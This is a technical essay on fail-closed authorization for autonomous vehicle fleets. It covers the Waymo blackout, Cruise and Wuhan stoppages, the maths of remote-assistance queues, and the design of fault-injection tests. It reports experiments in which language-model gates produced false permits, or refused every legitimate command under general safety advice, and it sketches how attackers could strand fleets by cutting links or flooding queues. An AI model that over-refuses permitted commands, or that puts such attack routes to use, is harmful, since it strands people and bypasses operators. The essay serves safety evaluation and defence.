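Suppose a company runs 800 driverless vehicles and each lacks a usable approval 1% of the time. If the losses are independent, about eight vehicles are waiting at any moment, scattered across the city, and there are rarely as many as 20. If the losses all come from one server that is down 1% of the time, all 800 vehicles wait together for about 14 minutes a day, and none wait the rest of the time. The average is the same in both cases, so a company that tracks only the average would miss the difference.

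Vehicles in a fleet share more than servers:

| Shared part | How it fails | Which vehicles lose permission |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | A mast loses power | All those in the area |
| Server | An update contains an error | All those that use it, in any district |
| Certificates | A batch issued on one day expires on one night | All those that depend on the batch |
| Approval staff | An unusual event prompts many requests | All those that ask, even over a working link |

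The street itself is shared too. A stopped vehicle can block another that still has its permission.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Many asked for confirmation at around the same time, so the agents fell behind and some cars stood waiting at junctions.

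Waymo (2026) gave more detail in written answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. A car that requests confirmation waits until an agent answers, so the cars failed closed whenever they were uncertain about a signal. The timeline below combines those answers with the account of the mayor's text messages in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

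| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service |
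| 20:24 | The chief executive replies that the reported locations are clear and all cars are parked or heading back |

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports his view, since Waymo had five hours between when the first traffic signals went dark and the surge in requests, and then took almost an hour to suspend the service.

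Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that the count includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing, but it probably counted stops rather than cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

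A Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. SFCTA counts at least three such cars, which delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the outage. Although three is a small number, a 40-minute ambulance delay can be fatal.

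California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the commission both said they were looking into the outage, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The figures above are therefore Waymo's answers to a regulator's questions, not a regulator's findings. Waymo also told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking to address. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026), however, reports that the mayor called for statewide standards for emergencies and major events after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July.

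Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should help staff react sooner. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they add to the queue.

### How a queue of requests grows

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Seventy agents who spend 30 seconds on each request can clear 140 a minute. If 800 cars each send a request every four minutes, 200 requests arrive each minute, and the backlog at first grows by 60 a minute.

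The growth slows because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. Let N be the number of cars, T the minutes a car drives between getting an answer and sending its next request, and C the number of requests the agents can clear each minute. The backlog, B, stops growing when the cars still moving send exactly C requests a minute:

(N − B) ÷ T = C

B = N − C × T

With the numbers above, B is 800 − 140 × 4, or 240 cars. Each car waits B ÷ C minutes for its answer, or about 1 minute 43 seconds, including the 30 seconds an agent spends on it.

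| Driving time between requests | Cars standing still | Time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 38 | 30 s |
| 4 minutes | 240 | 1 min 43 s |
| 2 minutes | 520 | 3 min 43 s |
| 1 minute | 660 | 4 min 43 s |

In the first row some agents are free, so the formula doesn't apply and every car gets an answer in 30 seconds. The agents can keep up until the driving time between requests falls to about 5.2 minutes. Below that, the number of stopped cars climbs quickly, although every agent is working as fast as before.

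Agents may also slow down, because a dark junction full of confused drivers takes longer to assess. If each request takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the number of stopped cars in the second row rises from 240 to 427, and the wait rises to more than four and a half minutes.

The commission counts a stop as a "stoppage event" only if it lasts at least two minutes. In the second row, 30% of the fleet is stopped at any moment, but the average stop is too short to count. A regulator who wants to detect this kind of overload also needs to know how many cars are waiting at once.

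The formula leaves out how the cars affect each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult when remote assistance handles each car separately. An agent could approve a crossing for a car that is stuck behind another still waiting for a response.

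The example can be compared with Waymo's reported staffing. *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the company's letter to Congress, reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The figure is from February 2026 and does not show how many agents were serving San Francisco on the night of the outage. The 70 include the Event Response Team, which The Star describes as the only group allowed to move a stopped vehicle.

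US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, a city cannot work out how large an emergency a company's staff could handle.

### Lost connections: Cruise and Wuhan

Extra agents do not help cars that cannot reach them. Cruise, General Motors' now-closed robotaxi company, had this problem in San Francisco in 2022. According to *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, a summary of reporting by Wired, its cars lost contact with the company's servers at least four times in the weeks after the start of May. On 28 June, nearly 60 cars without safety drivers lost contact. The outages left cars unable to move for substantial periods.

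A larger stoppage in Wuhan, China, may have been similar, but its cause is still unclear. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that calls to the police began at about 8:57 p.m. and that a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system failure".

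A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into the traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Estimates of Baidu's fleet in Wuhan range from more than 500 cars (GZH, *Táxis-robôs param na China por aparente 'falha técnica', diz polícia*, 2026) to more than 1,000 (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), so 100 cars would be between a tenth and a fifth of the fleet.

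A commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a broken connection with Baidu's cloud platform and a fallback that stopped the cars where they were. It also mentions several rear-end collisions, although the police had reported no injuries. Its explanation for the stoppage is plausible but unconfirmed. Later in July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had publicly disclosed details of the cause.

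Until someone does, Wuhan can't count as a case of lost permission, but it is better evidence about fallbacks. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suspected that the cars had made a "safe stop" whose designers may not have planned for many cars stopping at once. Stopping in a fast lane can be the best option left to one damaged car, but that doesn't make it suitable for 100 cars with working brakes and steering.

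Passengers also had trouble getting help. One said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency-button calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day and resumed it in three districts about four months later. The authorities also froze new robotaxi licences across China until they had completed a safety review.

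### Stopping a fleet on purpose

Fail-closed design makes it easier for an attacker to stop vehicles. An attacker would have to forge an approval or steal a key to send the delivery van into oncoming traffic, but can keep it at the barrier just by blocking a genuine approval. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles are often designed to pull over if they can't communicate with remote staff in time, so anyone who can interrupt the link can take those vehicles out of service.

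The number of vehicles affected depends on which shared part the attacker reaches. Radio interference affects only the vehicles in one area, while an attack on a server could affect a whole fleet. An attacker could also fill the agents' queue with false alarms without interfering with the link. The outage in San Francisco began with a fire, but the agents' backlog would have grown in the same way if the extra requests had been malicious.

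The senator has also warned that hostile actors could seize an overseas assistance centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). A gate that checks each instruction against the vehicle's own sensor data can limit that control. But if the captured centre stopped responding, every vehicle waiting for its answer would still be stranded.

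Failing open would be worse, since the same interference would then send vehicles into the oncoming lane. But the earlier comparison of harms changes when many vehicles stop. With its invented figures, refusing a single van was better when the chance of a bad command exceeded about 0.5%. If a whole street of vehicles stops and holds up an ambulance, each false refusal might do ten times as much harm, which would raise the threshold to about 4.8%. Permitting a command with a 2% chance of being wrong would then be the better choice for the fleet, although refusing it is better for a single van.

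The gate should not apply that result by becoming more lenient as the queue grows, because an attacker could then open it by overloading the staff. Any permission to act without an answer should depend on what the vehicle can establish for itself, and the conditions should be the same during an outage as in normal operation.

### Keeping a fleet moving

The queue example roughly compares three remedies. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest unchanged, with four minutes of driving between requests. The figures are averages, so random bunching would add some waiting.

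| Change | Cars standing still | Time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 1 min 43 s |
| Cars decide half the cases themselves | 47 | 30 s |
| 100 agents instead of 70 | 89 | 30 s |
| 600 cars instead of 800 | 67 | 30 s |

Local authority, which lets cars decide routine cases themselves, is the only one of the three that also helps when the link is down. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck's safety should not be affected if a remote specialist fails to respond for any reason, and that the truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. China may soon require something similar. The July commentary on Phoenix describes a draft mandatory standard under which a vehicle must handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

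The drawback is that cars will make some of these decisions wrongly. If they misjudged one dark signal in 1,000, they would make seven bad crossings in 7,000. Agents make mistakes too, as the school bus case in Austin showed, so the car alone should be compared with the car and an agent together. A company can do this from its own records by checking how often agents disagreed with the car and who was right. If agents almost always confirm the car's choice, the requests add delay and very little safety. Outsiders can't currently check this. When the senator asked what share of remote sessions changed a vehicle's plan, Aurora replied without giving a figure.

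Marking a region as blacked out extends local authority to many cars at once, so a mistaken or forged mark would affect every car in the region. The mark should therefore carry a signature and an expiry time, and each car should still have to confirm with its own sensors that the signal is dark and the junction is clear.

Spare staff are the simplest remedy for slow answers. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. But with 100 agents and ten minutes between requests, more than 60 would be idle at any time. Aurora has trained some existing employees, including former vehicle operators, as remote specialists. A company could keep such a reserve busy with other work until it is needed. The reserve should have its own power and network connection,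 because the event that causes the requests may also hit the company's buildings, as it did in San Francisco.

Staggering requests helps after a short outage, but it can't fix a lasting overload because it doesn't reduce the number of requests. If 800 cars reconnect and send requests at the same moment, the last car waits nearly six minutes, and by then the agent is looking at old images. If the cars spread their requests over six minutes, the agents can answer each one while its images are fresh. Agents could also deal first with cars that block a junction or a fire station.

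It is safer to close every gate on time and vary where the vehicles go next. If the company let some vehicles keep an expired permission longer so that they didn't all stop together, it would be accepting older evidence. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

A company can also limit how many vehicles one fault can stop. Suppose it divides 800 vehicles among four separate servers, each down 1% of the time. The chance that at least one server is down rises from 1% to about 4%, but a single failure now stops 200 vehicles instead of 800. A faulty update sent to all four servers at once can still stop the whole fleet, so the company also needs to stagger updates. It must also choose how to divide the fleet. If each server handles one district, a failure can block traffic in that district while the others keep moving. If each server handles vehicles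 from every district, a failure stops about a quarter of the vehicles in each, which could be enough to block the rest on narrow streets.

The easiest limit to apply may be withdrawing vehicles before the queue forms. In the example, 70 agents can support about 630 cars when each car drives four minutes between requests, but only 350 when the interval falls to two minutes. A company that tracks this interval can stop accepting new trips as soon as the fleet exceeds the number of cars its staff can support.

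The withdrawn vehicles need somewhere to go. During the San Francisco outage, a video showed Waymo cars crowding the street outside one of the company's depots. Parking places spread across the city would keep the blockage from moving from the junctions to the depot gate, provided the vehicles are authorized in advance to drive to them.

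## Which failures a controlled evaluation should test

Outages such as San Francisco's show how a fleet behaves when it loses permission, but their timing is uncontrolled and the records are incomplete. In a controlled evaluation, engineers remove an input at a chosen moment and compare the vehicle's response with a result they specified beforehand. The main published experiments on authorization test only whether a gate decides correctly when all its inputs are present.

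### Authorization tests with every input present

*From Intent to Action* tested five language models as the gate. In each of 202 scenarios, the model chose one of seven decisions, such as execute, refuse, ask for confirmation or leave the action to the driver. Executing the command was correct in 41 scenarios and wrong in the other 161.

Agreement with the reference decisions ranged from 40.1% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to 89.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Every model produced false permits under the full policy, and higher agreement did not always mean fewer of them. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference in 61.4% of scenarios but produced 22 false permits, compared with six for Llama 3.2 3B.

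The study also compared three sets of instructions for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Instructions | Agreement | False permits (of 161) | Legitimate commands refused (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format only | 29.2% | 3 | 37 |
| General safety advice | 28.2% | 0 | 41 |
| Full authorization policy | 40.1% | 6 | 17 |

General safety advice eliminated false permits, but only because the model refused all 41 legitimate commands. The model's agreement was 28.2%, the same score as a program that always answers "refuse", since 57 of the 202 scenarios call for a refusal.

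Chepuri and Srivastava tested a fixed program as the gate and used language models only as planners. The gate rejected all 109 unauthorized actions that the models proposed. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed 23 of them and Qwen2.5 7B proposed 86, in 120 live trials per model.

Those 109 actions fall into five of the six planned attack categories. Neither planner ever followed an instruction to use a capability outside the mission, so the only evidence that the gate blocks such actions is one hand-written case. That case belongs to a separate set of 18 actions, 11 unauthorized and seven legitimate. A physical-safety check alone allowed all 18, while the full system rejected only the 11 unauthorized ones.

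The most useful result for test design is the return to base that the gate accepted because its policy lacked the low-battery condition. A test that took its expected result from that policy would have counted the acceptance as a success. *From Intent to Action* has the same weakness, because its reference decisions follow the policy given to the models. Someone other than the policy's author should therefore write the expected results, based on the vehicle's safety requirements.

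Neither experiment provides much evidence about lost inputs. *From Intent to Action* assumes that the transcript of the command, the speaker's role and the authentication status are accurate. Chepuri and Srivastava mainly tested unauthorized commands, although their 16 unit tests also covered signatures, replay and required state readings. The actions in their experiment were symbols in a program, and they leave a simulator and a full robot control loop to future work.

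### Removing an input from a moving vehicle

*BT-Agent* (2026) runs robot tasks in a text-based simulation and, without warning, makes the robot's position data stale, missing or wrong. It repeats the same tasks without faults, so any difference in the outcome comes from the fault. Some faults falsely report that the robot has finished an action, which tests whether the agent checks the result. However, the faults affect an agent's skills, not the inputs a gate uses to decide whether to permit a command.

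*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a moving vehicle in a highway simulator. It changes the commands, for instance by skipping a checkpoint or sending the vehicle through a restricted area, but leaves the inputs in place. Nikou and colleagues combined a moving simulated vehicle with real security hardware, but they calculated the effect of old evidence rather than withholding evidence during a run.

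Brettin and colleagues simulated a moving vehicle losing its link and tested the braking that followed, but their model had no gate. The vehicles moved only forwards along a straight urban road. The driver behind was represented by one of two models, one of which brakes fully after a fixed reaction time.

None of these studies removes a permission input from a gate in a moving vehicle and then tracks both the gate's decision and the vehicle's response. Manufacturers or test authorities may have run such tests without publishing them. Tracking both the decision and the response is important because a correct refusal can still lead to a bad stop. According to *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, robot safety benchmarks suggest that failures often emerge over several steps of interaction, so a test that ends with the gate's decision would miss them.

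### A matrix of inputs and faults

Standards for safety-related communication already list the ways a message can go wrong. In standard 61784-3, IEC (2021), the international electrical standards body, names errors such as corruption, unintended repetition, incorrect sequence, loss, unacceptable delay, insertion and masquerade. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes shared software specifications, uses a similar list and defines masquerade as a receiver accepting non-authentic information as authentic.

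The matrix below applies these faults to the gate itself and five things it depends on. "False source" combines insertion, masquerade and wrong addressing. "Contradiction" is an addition, because communication standards cover damage to messages but not two intact messages that conflict.

| | Loss | Delay | Repetition | Wrong order | Corruption | False source | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
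| **Approval** | No answer arrives | A "yes" arrives 20 s late | A used approval arrives again | A cancellation overtakes the approval | The speed limit changes after signing | The signer has no right to approve | Two operators disagree |
| **Identity** | No key status | Key status is out of date | An old status reply arrives again | An old key list replaces a new one | The certificate is damaged | The approval names another van | Certificate and message name different people |
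| **Vehicle state** | No speed reading | The speed is 2 s old | The speed freezes | An old reading replaces a new one | 50 km/h becomes 0 | A forged speed message arrives | Wheels show 0, satellite shows 30 km/h |
| **Clock** | No time after a restart | The clock runs slow | The clock stops | The time jumps back | The year is wrong | A forged time reply arrives | Two clocks differ by 10 s |
| **Policy store** | The file is missing | A new rule arrives late | A backup restores old rules | Version 6 replaces version 7 | The file is half written | An unknown key signed the rules | Two rules conflict |
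| **Gate** | The program crashes | A decision takes 2 s | One permit goes out twice | Decisions leave in the wrong order | A memory fault flips a refusal | Another program imitates the gate | Main and backup gates disagree |

The columns test different protections. The OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures*, part of a standard for industrial machines, matches each communication error with the measures that detect it. A sequence number can detect a lost message, but only a timeout detects unacceptable delay and only a data integrity check detects corruption. If an engineer tests the van by dropping one message, the gap in the sequence numbers reveals the loss when the next message arrives, so the engineer might not notice that the timeout is disabled.

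Where the tester injects a fault also affects which protection is tested. AUTOSAR notes that lower network layers discard a message if they detect an error in it. If the tester flips a bit in a network packet, the damaged message may never reach the gate, and the run tests message loss again. To test the gate's own integrity check, the tester has to change the content and then recompute the network checksum.

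A lost cancellation is harder to detect than a lost speed reading. Speed readings are due every few milliseconds, so the van can detect a missing one, but a cancellation has no scheduled time. AUTOSAR warns that its protection may miss loss and delay when messages are not periodic. A test can drop only the cancellation and leave the heartbeat running. One way to pass is to include the number of the operator's latest decision in every heartbeat. If the heartbeat refers to decision 5 and the van has received only decision 4, the gate can close.

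Contradictions can also disappear before they reach the gate. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026) gave language models 100 contradictory instructions for a robot. The number of conflicts recognized ranged from 45 to all 100, depending on the model. If a model drops one of two conflicting clauses, the next checker receives a plan that looks consistent. The study's 37 other injected faults, such as malformed messages and out-of-range values, never changed the robot's mission. A tester should therefore insert contradictions both at the gate and at the start of the chain, where the operator speaks or the sensor measures.

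The matrix has 42 cells. Testing each with the van parked, driving normally and halfway through a pass requires 126 test cases, not counting repeats. Some cells may not apply to a particular design, but the test plan should explain any omissions.

### Faults between the cells

**Loss between the check and the action.** A gate may correctly approve a command, but the approval may end a few milliseconds later, before the command reaches the wheels. *ZeroGate* (2026), which describes a gate for AI software agents, includes several tests of this kind. In one, eight processes tried to use the same single-use pass at once, and only the first was supposed to succeed. In another, the experimenters killed a process after it had recorded a permission but before it could act.

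For the van, the tester could stop the gate's computer after it records the start of a pass but before it sends the command. After a restart, the van should stay where it is and request a new approval, because the road may have changed. In a second run, the tester could hold the approved command for half a second and then release it. The steering and brake electronics should reject it as too old.

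A command can also fail after the gate sends it. Autoware.Auto's failure analysis includes commands that the vehicle does not acknowledge or carry out. A test should therefore block a brake command after it leaves the gate and check that the van detects the missing deceleration and tries another way to stop.

Testing two losses together gives 861 possible pairs from the 42 cells, or 2,583 cases across the three driving situations. Testers can start with pairs that have a likely common cause. A tunnel can cut off both the radio link and the satellite position, and a restart can affect both the clock and the record of used approvals. In the most informative pairs, the second loss disables the fallback for the first, as when a vehicle loses the link and then the side sensors it needs to pull over.

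**Recovery.** Each run should continue after the fault ends. The tester restores the input, releases any delayed messages and checks which commands the gate accepts. Zabolotnii shows why recovery requires a gate with memory. The full set of rules gave the expected result in all 18 hand-written sequences. A version that used only the current inputs did so in 12, and a version that let approvals survive a change of context or policy did so in 13. A test with only one decision would not have distinguished the three versions.

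**A path around the gate.** To find a bypass, the tester can crash the gate and make the planner keep sending a harmless but unusual command, such as a steering angle of 1.23 degrees. If that value appears on the wires to the steering motor, another path exists. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest using unique markers in a similar way to trace untrusted text through their system. The motors should be disconnected for the first runs. The test also has to cover maintenance tools, the remote-driving channel and any backup computer, because engineers often add such paths after the original design.

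### Three test cases

The cases below use the delivery van and the responses proposed earlier for each lost input. The time and distance limits are illustrative.

| | Approval lost during a pass | Identity unknown at the barrier | Speed lost in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | The van is 10 m into an approved 30 m pass at 15 km/h. A second barrier is 200 m ahead. | The van is standing at the barrier with a working link. An operator has just sent a genuine approval. | The van is driving at 50 km/h on a straight street. Its doors may unlock only below 3 km/h. |
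| **Injected fault** | The tester cuts the link in both directions for 60 s, then submits a command to pass the second barrier. | The tester blocks the signed statement that the operator's key is still valid. The last one is 10 minutes old, and the limit is 30 s. | The tester disconnects every speed source, then submits a command to unlock the doors. |
| **Expected gate decision** | Permit commands that complete the first pass. Refuse the second pass. | Refuse the pass and record "key status out of date". | Refuse to unlock and record "speed missing". Permit gentle braking as a protective action. |
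| **Expected vehicle response** | Finish the remaining 20 m, return to its lane, then pull over. | Hold still, request a new statement and alert security staff. | Brake at about 2 m/s² and stop in lane with hazard lights on. |
| **Pass condition** | The van is back in its lane within 6 s of the fault, stays inside the approved strip and never starts the second pass. | The van does not move. The log gives the right reason, and the gate still accepts a signed stop command. | The doors stay locked. The van stops within 55 m of the fault and stays in its lane. |
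| **Legitimate command that must pass** | With the link working, the van receives a new approval and passes the second barrier. | The same approval arrives with a statement 5 s old, and the van starts the pass. | With the sensors working, the van stops normally and then unlocks the doors. |

The 6-second limit in the first case leaves a small margin, since the van takes 4.8 seconds to travel 20 metres at 15 km/h. In the third case, braking from 50 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about 48 metres, and 0.3 seconds of detection adds about 4 metres. A separate device on the test track should measure speed and distance, because the van's own record may contain the fault under test.

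*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* specifies each fault as F = (τ, a, d, s, h), where τ is the type, a the condition that triggers it, d its duration, s its severity and h the expected hazard. In the first case, the type is link loss, the trigger is reaching 10 metres into the pass, the duration is 60 seconds, the severity is loss in both directions, and the expected hazard is a second pass that nobody has approved. Another team could use these five values to repeat the fault.

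The paired commands show whether the van refused for the right reason. A van with a jammed parking brake would appear to pass the identity case, but it would fail when it still didn't move after the fresh statement arrived. Zabolotnii found a similar false success in his experiment. One of the simpler comparison systems seemed to catch a trick with file links, but it was reacting to how the test had written the file path. After he corrected the path, the system let every such trick through.

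The speed case needs a second version in which a component replaces the missing speed with zero. The gate should then detect that the motor has been driving the wheels or that the position is changing. The OPC Foundation's standard allows substitute values when the error rate is too high, but it also requires an indicator that the receiving software can check. The tester should confirm that this indicator reaches the gate with the substitute value.

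### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because a poor design can do well on any one of them.

| Measure | Definition | How a poor design can score well |
|---|---|---|
| False permit rate | Wrongly permitted commands ÷ all commands the gate should stop | Refuse everything |
| False refusal rate | Wrongly refused commands ÷ all commands the gate should permit | Permit everything |
| Time to close | Time from the loss of an input until the gate stops permitting commands that need it | Use a timeout so short that normal delays trigger it |
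| Distance without permission | Distance the vehicle covers on commands that nothing authorizes any longer | Brake hard in front of following traffic |
| Minimal risk condition | Share of runs that end in a stable stop, with the place and time of each | Stop just beyond a bend |
| Errors on reopening | Openings before the evidence has recovered, plus old commands the gate releases | Never reopen |

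False refusals should include every legitimate command that the gate blocks or delays, however the decision is labelled. *From Intent to Action* counts only outright refusals, which gives Llama 3.2 3B a rate of 17 in 41 legitimate commands under the full policy. But the model responded to another 12 in some other way, such as asking for confirmation, and executed only the remaining 12, so 29 of the 41 did not go ahead. A needless question does less harm than a refusal when the car is parked, but when it is moving, the delay may mean the command is carried out too late.

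AUTOSAR divides the response to a fault into detection time and reaction time, and defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the longest a fault can last before a hazard occurs. Detection and reaction together must fit within that interval. If a wrong steering command would take the van over the centre line in 1.2 seconds, and the van needs 0.4 seconds to react, the gate has at most 0.8 seconds to detect the fault. Testers should time each interval with one clock, as Nikou and colleagues did, so that a difference between two clocks doesn't look like a delay.

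Distance without permission excludes protective actions, since designers have authorized those in advance. In the speed case, the van travels about 4 metres before the gate closes and another 48 metres while braking gently. Counting all 52 metres as unauthorized would favour hard braking at 8 m/s², which needs only 12 metres but makes a rear-end collision more likely. The test record should list the two distances separately.

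Chepuri and Srivastava combine security and usefulness in one score, the harmonic mean of the share of attacks that fail and the share of legitimate tasks that succeed. A gate that lets through 10% of attacks and all legitimate commands scores 0.95, the same as a gate that stops every attack but refuses 10% of legitimate commands. These results are very different for a van about to enter the oncoming lane, so an evaluation should set a separate minimum for each measure.

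### What zero failures proves

Suppose a gate wrongly permits a share p of the unauthorized commands it receives. The chance that n independent trials contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3 ÷ n.

| Result | Highest failure rate still consistent with it |
|---|---|
| Chepuri and Srivastava: 0 false permits in 109 live attacks | 2.7% |
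| Chepuri and Srivastava: 0 false permits in 11 hand-written attacks | 24% |
| Chepuri and Srivastava: 0 false refusals in 7 legitimate actions | 35% |
| *Natural-Language to Nav2*: 0 of 37 faults let through | 7.8% |

A gate with a false permit rate of 2.7% would let through 27 of every 1,000 unauthorized commands. The limit for false refusals is much weaker because the test included so few legitimate actions. A tester needs 59 trials without a failure to show a rate below 5%, 299 to show a rate below 1%, and 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1%.

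The denominator also matters. Chepuri and Srivastava count only the 109 trials in which the planner proposed an unauthorized action. Counting all 240 would have lowered the upper limit to 1.2%, but in the other 131 the gate had nothing to stop.

A failure that engineers later repair still belongs in the record. If one of the 109 actions had passed, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been about 4.3%. After repairing the gate, the engineers could start a new count, but only with new cases. Zabolotnii changed his gate after a first run exposed seven gaps, and the repaired gate then made no such errors on the same cases. He acknowledges that this result is weak evidence about other cases, and a test with violations written by another company's AI model confirmed this.

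All these limits hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the commands the gate will meet in use. Repeated runs of a deterministic check are not independent. If a program compares "van 12" with "van 17" and refuses, it will refuse every time, so a thousand runs count as one observation and give no information about a mistake in another line of code.

Test collections can contain hidden repeats. An earlier version of Zabolotnii's study reported 280 cases, but an internal review found that most were near-copies, with one template per class repeated 20 times. He replaced them with 174 cases that each work in a different way. The 109 live attacks on Chepuri and Srivastava's gate have some of the same problem, because they came from only five categories and many probably led to the same comparison in the code.

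Repeating a test is useful when something relevant changes between runs, such as the network load, the wetness of the road or the exact moment of the fault. Suppose the van's gate handles a command every 30 milliseconds and makes an error only if the approval ends during one particular millisecond of that cycle. A fault at a random moment has a 1 in 30 chance of exposing the error, so the tester needs 89 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the tester instead makes the fault occur one millisecond later in the cycle each time, 30 runs cover the whole cycle.

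*ZeroGate* treats each of its ten fault scenarios as one recorded history and does not estimate a failure rate from them. A test plan for the van can likewise report which cells of the matrix it covered, and give failure rates only for faults whose timing or conditions varied at random.

### Simulation, hardware and the closed track

Each setting can answer questions that the others can't.

| Setting | Tests that belong there | What it can miss |
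|---|---|---|
| Simulation | All cells of the matrix, paired losses, collisions and thousands of different timings | Errors in the simulated brakes, sensors or drivers |
| Real hardware with a simulated vehicle | Crashes, restarts, wrong clocks, damaged storage, overload and paths around the gate | Tyre grip, vibration and real radio coverage |
| Closed track | Stopping distance, lane keeping after a loss, sensor faults in motion and recovery | Rare events and the variety of public traffic |

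Testing should start in simulation, where a failed test harms nobody. Simulation is also the only practical way to test cases where a car follows closely or a train approaches. But its results depend on its models. The simulation by Brettin and colleagues models only movement along the lane, so it can't show whether a following driver would steer around the stopped car or whether the car would drift out of its lane.

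Timing and crash tests need to run on the computer that will go into the van. A simulated gate may close in 50 milliseconds while the real one takes 400 because it waits for a security chip. Hardware tests can also cut the power at awkward moments, such as halfway through writing a new policy. *ZeroGate* killed processes but did not test power loss or damaged storage, either of which could erase the record that stops someone from using an approval twice.

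On the track, the approval and speed cases should begin at walking pace with a safety driver who has a separate brake. Testers can tow a soft dummy car behind the van to check whether gentle braking leaves enough space. A track can't reproduce the tunnels and tall buildings that affect radio coverage on the van's route, but testers can record the real link there, with the van under normal control, and replay the interruptions on the track.

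Track runs are too slow to establish low failure rates. At ten minutes each, 299 runs take about 50 hours and 2,995 take about 500. A few dozen runs are enough to compare the van's closing times and stopping distances with the simulator's predictions. If the van needs 60 metres to stop but the simulator predicted 52, the engineers have to correct the simulator and rerun the simulated cases that depend on braking.
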